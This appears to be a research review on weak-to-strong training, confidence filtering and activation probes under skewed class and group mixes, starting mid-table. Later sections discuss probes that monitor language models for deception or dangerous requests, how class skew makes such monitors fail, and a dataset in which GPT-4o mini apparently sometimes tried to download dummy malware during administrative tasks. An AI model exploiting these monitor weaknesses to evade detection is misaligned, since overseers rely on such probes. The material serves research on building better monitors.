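| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the shares match and the pool is large enough, the student always improves on its supervisor, even if the supervisor's training data were badly skewed. The fourth row is Liu and colleagues' example of failure, with shares of 0.4 and 0.1. There the student does worse than its supervisor once D exceeds 12.5 × (k − 1), however much unlabelled data is added. With a single group feature, this happens when the groups are at least 3.5 standard deviations apart.

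If the two models represent the groups in overlapping ways, the best unlabelled share can differ from the labelled one. In a simulation with a labelled share of 0.1, the best unlabelled share rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the groups moved apart in the student's features.

The formula probably overstates the danger. Items from two well-separated groups lie around two centres, so their group features are widely spread, and a supervisor trained on them estimates the effect of those features more precisely. The derivation appears to omit this spread, because its covariance matrix contains η_ℓ² but should contain η_ℓ when the group label is either 0 or 1. If the missing term is restored and the student does not represent the groups at all, the errors in the fourth row become 2.07 for the supervisor and 1.31 for the student, so the student still does better. The student's error still grows with the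 square of the gap between the shares, but more slowly. Liu and colleagues' simulations agree with their formula, which suggests that they drew the simulated group features around one shifted centre instead of two.

### Tests on four sets of images

The experiments on real images do not depend on the formula. Liu and colleagues took five pretrained image models, froze them, and trained a final classification layer on each. In each of the ten possible pairs, the model that was weaker on a given dataset supervised the stronger one. The test sets had equal numbers of images from every group.

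When the supervisor had learned from balanced groups, a more balanced pool was usually better for the student. Raising the minority share of the pool from zero increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 comparisons. It also increased the gain in worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, in 29 of 30.

A supervisor trained on the original, skewed images gave the opposite result. The next table gives the number of pairs in which the student gained less from a balanced pool than from one with the original minority share.

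| Image set | What goes together | Original minority share | Gain in average accuracy fell | Gain in worst-group accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 5% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender of faces | 0.5% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 9 of 10 | not defined |

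The supervisor was the same for both pools, so a smaller gain means a worse student. The direction is fairly consistent, although the ten pairs share only five models, so they are not independent.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) found that a model trained on its own predicted labels can stop using a spurious feature if that feature is not correlated with the label in the unlabelled data. The result requires well-separated classes and a reasonably accurate starting model. A supervisor trained on few or no minority images may be too inaccurate on them to meet the second condition.

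Other kinds of mismatch between the supervisor's data and the student's also harm the student. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student performing worse than its supervisors when the data shifted. In one of their tests, the supervisor learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs and the shifted data were artificially corrupted photographs. The students in that test rarely used their abilities as fully as they did without a shift.

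### Retraining on the student's most confident images

Liu and colleagues' remedy requires no group labels and has three steps:

1. Train the strong student on all the weak labels.
2. Rank the pool by the entropy of the student's predictions and keep the fraction with the lowest entropy.
3. Retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for those images, using a noise-tolerant loss.

The language-model filters ranked labels by the supervisor's confidence, whereas this one ranks images by the student's confidence and still trains on the supervisor's labels. The two models can disagree about a kept image, which is why the loss matters. It is called generalised cross-entropy:

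loss = (1 − s^q) ÷ q

Here s is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a weak label that the student gives a probability of 1% produces a gradient only 4% as large as it would under cross-entropy, while a label given 90% produces one 93% as large.

Liu and colleagues tested the remedy with a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, and with a balanced supervisor and a skewed pool. They excluded pairs in which neither model was consistently the weaker one. The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of the remaining 70 combinations. All three failures occurred with the skewed supervisor and balanced pool, and all involved the pretrained model MAE.

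Worst-group accuracy rose by 21% on Waterbirds, 8% on BG-COCO and 4% on BFFHQ. These are relative gains, so a 21% rise would take accuracy from 60% to about 73%. The Waterbirds gain is the average of 32% with the skewed supervisor and 10% with the balanced one.

The remedy also had an advantage because Liu and colleagues tuned it, searching up to 14 combinations of q and the fraction kept, while ordinary training had no such settings. Where they needed a validation set, they took a fifth of the group-balanced test data. Someone without true labels for a balanced sample could not tune the method this way and might see smaller gains.

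On Waterbirds, the remedy also beat the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues: its relative improvement in average accuracy was five to six percentage points larger. That loss usually sets its threshold to split examples evenly between the classes, which would be wrong for the skewed pool, where only 23% of the birds are waterbirds. This mismatch cannot explain the whole difference, because the confidence loss trailed by at least as much on the balanced pool.

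### How much of the gain came from losing the minority

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the filter's effect on the group mix. With a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, the images on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group. The filter therefore lowered the minority share of the unlabelled data from 0.5 towards the supervisor's share of 0.05 or less, as the theory recommends.

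To measure what each part of the method contributed, they removed the selection step by retraining on the whole pool and, separately, replaced the noise-tolerant loss with cross-entropy. The table shows how many points of average accuracy each part added.

| Image set | Selection, skewed supervisor | Loss, skewed supervisor | Selection, balanced supervisor | Loss, balanced supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
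| Waterbirds | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| BFFHQ | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| BG-COCO | 3.4 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet-9 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

With a skewed supervisor, selection accounted for most of the gain, which fits the theory. But selection also added several points with a balanced supervisor and a skewed pool. The theory predicts that losing minority images should hurt there, because lowering their unlabelled share from 0.05 to 0 would move it further from their labelled share of 0.5. Something else must have helped, probably the more accurate labels of confident images.

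More accurate labels could explain much of the skewed-supervisor result too. The confident images had almost entirely correct weak labels, so the filter removed both minority images and wrong labels, and no experiment separated their effects. Changing the minority share directly doesn't separate them, because a skewed supervisor mislabels many of the minority images added to balance the pool.

A small example shows why those labels do so much damage. Suppose the pool has 1,000 images from each Waterbirds group, and the supervisor is right on 95% of majority images and 40% of minority ones. It then labels this share of each group "waterbird":

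| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 95% | 40% |
| Landbird | 60% | 5% |

Changing the bird changes the share by 35 points, and changing the background changes it by 55. A student that fits these labels learns to rely more on the background than on the bird. If the filter removes both minority groups, the bird and the background always agree, and the labels no longer favour either feature. Which one the student uses then depends on its pretrained features, and a strong student may already represent birds well.

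This also explains why the usual remedies for spurious correlations do the opposite of this filter. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) notes that methods without group labels often repeat minority images or images that the model gets wrong. In ordinary training these images have true labels, so repeating them teaches the model not to rely on the background. In weak-to-strong training, an image on which the student disagrees with its label may be a minority image, a mislabelled one or both, so repeating it could reinforce the supervisor's mistake.

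Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, describe a different way skewed data can help. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on number sequences where a shortcut gave the right answer in a set fraction of the examples. A two-layer model did not learn the real rule in any run when the shortcut was right half the time, but learned it in 77% of runs when the shortcut was right 90% of the time. One-layer models kept relying on the shortcut. The experiments used true labels and no filter, so they support only the general point that a capable model can sometimes learn the right rule from skewed data.

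### Confident answers that widen the gap

An older finding seems to contradict the remedy. In selective classification, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the case to a doctor. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on three image datasets and two text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. A stricter threshold raised average accuracy on all five, but it helped the worst-performing group least or harmed it.

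On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the spurious feature is gender, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model abstained more. On Waterbirds, chest X-rays and online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of the questions the model was most confident about raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

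In the X-ray case, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need treatment.

Jones and colleagues trace the effect to confident mistakes, which are especially common in the worst groups. An answer's margin is the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. They prove that when a group's margins have a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped distribution, a confidence threshold raises the group's accuracy if the model gets more than half of the group right and lowers it if the model gets less than half right.

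A hypothetical example shows that their result and the remedy are compatible. In it, a pool has equal numbers of majority and minority images, and a model classifies 90% of the majority and 40% of the minority correctly. The margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Images kept | Majority answers correct | Minority answers correct | Minority share of kept images | Wrong minority labels, as a share of kept images |
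|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 48% | 98% | 32% | 35% | 24% |
| 2 | 14% | 99.8% | 23% | 18% | 14% |

After filtering, the kept answers for minority cases are more likely to be wrong, which hurts anyone who acts on them. But a student trained on the kept labels sees fewer misleading examples, because the minority shrinks faster than its accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues scored the answers that passed the filter, while Liu and colleagues scored a retrained student on every test image.

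The remedy works only if the student is unsure about the minority. If the model in the example got 10% of the minority right, its minority margins would have the same distribution as the majority's, but with the sign flipped. A threshold of 1 would then keep 62% of both groups, leaving the minority share at one half, and 98% of the kept minority labels would be wrong. Liu and colleagues' students had strong pretrained features, which may have kept them from being so confidently wrong, but this may not hold for other tasks.

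The same concern applies to repeated training on a model's own labels. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) found that groups that start with higher accuracy get better pseudo-labels and gain more from them, while groups that start with low accuracy can become less accurate.

Jones and colleagues propose equalising performance across groups before filtering. They trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest. Confidence thresholds then raised accuracy at similar rates in every group, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, which weak-to-strong projects rarely have.

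### From groups to classes

Removing a minority group can leave the class mix unchanged, so Liu and colleagues' success with a skewed set does not show that a skew between classes is harmless. If a filter dropped all 240 minority images from the original Waterbirds training set, waterbirds would still be 23.2% of the rest. In the balanced BG-COCO pool, dropping every cat outdoors and every dog indoors would leave 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs. Liu and colleagues do not report the class shares among the images their filter kept.

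The student can also recover from losing a group more easily than from losing a class. Pictures of ducks on water show the shape of a duck, so a student with good features can recognise a duck in a field without having trained on one. In the 10,000-item example, the "yes" items can't teach the student to recognise "no" items in the same way. If a filter kept only "yes" labels, a student could fit them all by always answering "yes".

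The value of accurate labels does carry over, and they also mattered in Wang and colleagues' tests with CLIP. But a skew between classes may need a further correction, such as prior reweighting, because it can give the student a wrong prior, which a skew between groups, such as topics or difficulty levels, does not.

Sometimes the two kinds of skew occur together. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) simulated this on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The rare class had 100 images, 90% of which had the same value of the hospital feature, compared with 10% in the common class. Adding images of the common class at first raised the average accuracy over the four groups, because the classifier learned better features and relied less on the hospital. At the largest imbalance tested, a factor of 30, accuracy fell again. The experiment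 used true labels, so it doesn't show the effect of a filter's mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Liu and colleagues, or an independent test of their remedy on language models or on a pool where a confidence filter skews both the classes and the groups.

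## Training sets with almost only one class: how much skew a strong model tolerates

A strict filter can leave a class with very few labels, like the 15 mixed skies, or with none, like the 60 classes lost with CLIP. It is hard to tell how much this harms a student, because the filter also changes which items survive and how accurate their labels are. Two studies of language models avoid this problem by setting the class mix directly, one without labels and the other with true labels.

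### Probes and unsupervised elicitation

At each layer, a language model represents every token of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probing began as a way to find out what information a model's layers contain, and researchers have since turned it into a low-compute way to monitor models for deception or dangerous requests.

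Unsupervised elicitation means getting a pretrained model to apply what it has learned to a task without giving it any labels. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does this by fine-tuning a model on labels it generated itself. The method works only if the model already represents the relevant concept prominently. It failed when the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the task indicated that preference.

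Without labels, nobody knows the class mix. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the code available for training a malicious-code detector is likely to be harmless. They tested how several elicitation methods perform when the training set is skewed.

### Why a one-sided set should defeat these methods

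Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a linear probe in four steps:

1. Write two versions of each claim, one ending in "True" and one in "False".
2. Record the model's activations at the last token of each version.
3. Subtract the average of all the "True" versions from each "True" version, and do the same for the "False" versions. This removes the effect of the word itself.
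4. Train the probe to give the two versions of each claim confident and opposite answers.

A related method replaces the fourth step with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the difference between the two versions varies most.

The third step causes trouble when the classes are unequal. Suppose the difference between the two versions contains a signal of +1 for correct claims and −1 for wrong ones. If a share p of the claims is correct, the average signal is 2p − 1, and subtracting it leaves a variance of 4p(1 − p). This is 1 for a balanced set, 0.36 when 90% of the claims are correct, 0.04 at 99% and 0 at 100%. Other features, such as the length of the text, keep their full variance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found that unsupervised probes pick up whatever feature is most prominent,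 so a skewed set makes them more likely to pick up the wrong one.

Correct labels don't help if every claim belongs to one class. Canavan and colleagues note in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a summary of their paper, that no classifier with a convex loss could then do better than chance. After the subtraction, the "True" and "False" versions have the same average activations, so a linear probe gives both groups the same average score. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at its average score, so the best probe ignores the activations.

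### Maths solutions: only wrong answers, or only right ones

Canavan and colleagues used solutions that language models had written to GSM8K word problems for the 2025 elicitation study, keeping one correct and one incorrect solution per question. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They tested methods that use activations or answers from Llama 3.1 8B and scored each method by AUC.

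CCS and PCA probes trained on only incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better, but probes trained on only correct solutions did significantly worse. The variance argument predicts failure in both cases, since 4p(1 − p) is zero at 0% and 100%. Canavan and colleagues call the result for incorrect solutions surprising and the result for correct ones expected, but do not explain the difference.

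One possible explanation is that the probes detect whether the model represents a solution as correct, which can differ from whether it is correct. Suppose that an 8B model, which has to judge each solution without working through it, represents 95% of the correct solutions as correct but also 40% of the incorrect ones. The variance of the signal is then 0.19 in a set of only correct solutions, 0.88 in a balanced set and 0.96 in a set of only incorrect ones. A set with only one class by its true labels could therefore still be well mixed in the model's representation. Canavan and colleagues did not test this, but comparing how widely the probe's scores vary within each class could check it.

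The scores are also somewhat optimistic because they depend on two choices that need true labels, which a real user of these methods would not have. An unsupervised probe finds a direction but not which end of it means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher AUC. They also used the model layer that worked best for CCS on the original maths problems.

### Shell commands: almost only safe examples

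The second task was to tell safe sequences of shell commands from malicious ones. GPT-4o mini had written the commands for an earlier study. In some runs it carried out a system administrator's task honestly, and in others it also tried to download and run dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues cut each sequence to ten steps, which left 3,438 sequences, about two-thirds of them safe. They trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe and tested on different administrative tasks, using both Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

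When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only one method had an AUC above 0.75. It trains a probe on easy, labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies the probe to the commands. The proportion of safe commands cannot affect this method, because it never trains on them. Its AUC was 0.87 with the 70B model. With the 8B model it was only 0.67, whereas CCS on a balanced set of commands reached 0.75.

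Class skew explains only part of these low scores. The unsupervised methods already did poorly when 50% of the examples were safe, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to prominent features such as length, and the skew often lowered the scores further. A probe could also score well partly by recognising a weaker model's style, because that model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

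Canavan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, labeling the training set with a weak classifier and then resampling it to balance those rough labels. Balancing by weak label already fell short when 20% of the pool was "yes", and it would help even less with a very rare class. If 1% of commands were malicious and the classifier were again 80% accurate, balancing would raise the share of truly malicious commands to only about 2%. A confidence filter could do better if the classifier is more confident about its correct "malicious" labels than about its many false alarms.

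### A handful of positives and many negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested the opposite situation, in which every label is true but one class has very few examples. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark from those of Llama 3.3 70B. They presented the work at a 2025 workshop as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

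Tyagi and Heimersheim compared two ways of training probes with a given number of positives (spam emails or dishonest answers). One kept all the negatives (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers), and the other kept only as many negatives as positives. They used balanced test sets, and they also tested the spam probes on text messages, a kind of data the probes had not trained on. The table shows how much higher the scores were with all the negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe finds when it wrongly flags 1% of the negatives.

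| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Keeping the extra negatives helped when positives were very scarce, but the advantage in AUC nearly vanished with 50 or more positives. The benefit did not carry over reliably to text messages, where keeping the extra negatives lowered recall at both sizes.

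The gain from surplus negatives is limited because the error also depends on the number of positives. Some of the probes compare an item with the average activations of each class. If both classes are equally spread out, the squared error in the estimated difference between the averages is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n is the number of positives and m the number of negatives. This sum is 0.40 with five of each and 0.20 with five positives and 1,750 negatives, the same as with ten of each. Surplus negatives therefore help these probes at most as much as doubling the balanced set would. With 100 positives, they also nearly halve the sum, from 0.020 to 0.011, but by then the error is too small to matter much.

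Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write more spam in the style of the real examples to increase the number of positives. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty gave worse results than doubling, probably because the generated emails were too alike. Someone with a nearly empty class could try this, but it only varies the examples the filter kept and adds no information about the kinds it dropped.

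Stronger models also seem to tolerate a shortage of positives better. In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on the larger models often needed fewer positives to reach the same score, although the trend was uneven. This is encouraging for strong students, but the tests used spam, which is an easy concept for any current model. They also excluded items that the model misclassified, so the results cover only cases where the model already had the right answer.

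### Discard, keep, or keep and reweight

Someone with 3,000 "yes" labels and ten "no" labels can discard the surplus "yes" labels, train on all the labels as they are, or train on all of them and give the "no" labels more weight in the loss. Tyagi and Heimersheim's result mostly supports the last option. Their linear probes and the probes that took input from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a longer list of mostly zero features, used class weights whenever they trained on all the negatives. Attention probes, which learn how much each token should count, apparently had no class weights. Their AUC was lower with all the negatives, and their recall was often high with balanced data.

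Studies of larger networks favour subsampling over reweighting. Subsampling discards majority examples at random until the groups are equal. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that as networks grew, worst-group error rose with reweighting and fell with subsampling. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) recommends trying subsampling first, because it trains faster, depends less on regularisation and is more stable in long training runs. In one of its tests on photographs of faces, the best reweighted model had stopped training after seeing only 44% of the majority examples, so it had in effect subsampled them.

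Surplus majority examples can do harm because the most extreme examples of a larger class tend to lie further from its centre. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites theory from 2023 that attributes the harm to these extremes, for classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between the classes. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve and the two centres are six standard deviations apart. Among 1,000 "yes" items, the one nearest to the "no" side lies on average 3.2 standard deviations from its centre, while the nearest of ten "no" items lies only 1.5 from its own. A border midway between these two items is 0.85 standard deviations too close to the "no" centre. It puts about 1.6% of all "no" items on the wrong side, compared with 0.1% for a border midway between the centres. Subsampling to ten of each removes this bias, but the border then varies more from one sample to the next.

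*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends reweighting if the model is too small to fit every training example, because this uses the data more efficiently, and subsampling if the model is large enough to fit them all. This rule does not quite explain the probe results. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 activations per token, about twice the number of training emails, so a linear probe could have fitted every email. But the linear probes had L2 regularisation, which preserved part of the effect of class weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

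The choice of metric probably also explains some of the disagreement. A misplaced decision threshold lowers accuracy on the minority class but does not change AUC. It does not change recall at a 1% false-alarm rate either, because calculating that recall sets a new threshold on the test data. Subsampling could therefore correct a misplaced threshold without improving either of the metrics that Tyagi and Heimersheim used.

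In both lines of work, the size of the minority matters most. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) tested neural networks and found that adding only minority examples raised accuracy by about 6%, while adding only majority examples helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered it. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* also cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced set can make it much more robust than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. Fine-tuning a pretrained model is closer to the situation of a strong student.

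If the smallest class in a filtered set has hundreds of labels, discarding the surplus from the larger classes should hurt the student only slightly, and it is the safer choice if the student will train until it fits every label. If the smallest class has ten or fewer, discarding the surplus leaves almost nothing to train on. It is then probably better to keep every label and use class weights and strong regularisation, at least for a probe or another small classifier on frozen features.

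### True labels and weak ones

Weak labels make a small class less useful than these experiments suggest, because Tyagi and Heimersheim's positives were all genuine. If one of five "no" labels is wrong, the average of the "no" class moves a fifth of the way towards the "yes" average, and class weights amplify the mistake. Errors in the majority class matter less to a probe that compares averages. If 1% of 1,750 "yes" labels are wrong, about 18 "no" items are mislabelled, more than the five labelled "no", but the "yes" average moves only 1% of the way towards the "no" average. A student that fits every label individually would not have this protection.

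Confidence filtering also keeps the examples of a class that were easiest for the supervisor, whereas Tyagi and Heimersheim drew theirs at random. A student trained on filtered examples has to handle items unlike them, so the mixed results on text messages may be a better guide to its performance than the gains on emails.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested skew and wrong labels separately. They trained probes on 113 yes/no datasets, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95% in one test and flipping up to half of the training labels at random in another. Their test sets had the same class mix as the training sets, an advantage that a student trained on filtered labels does not have.

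Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or weak-to-strong methods. Training a probe leaves the underlying model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change a student's representations to fit a lopsided training set, so a fine-tuned student might tolerate less skew than a probe on the same model.
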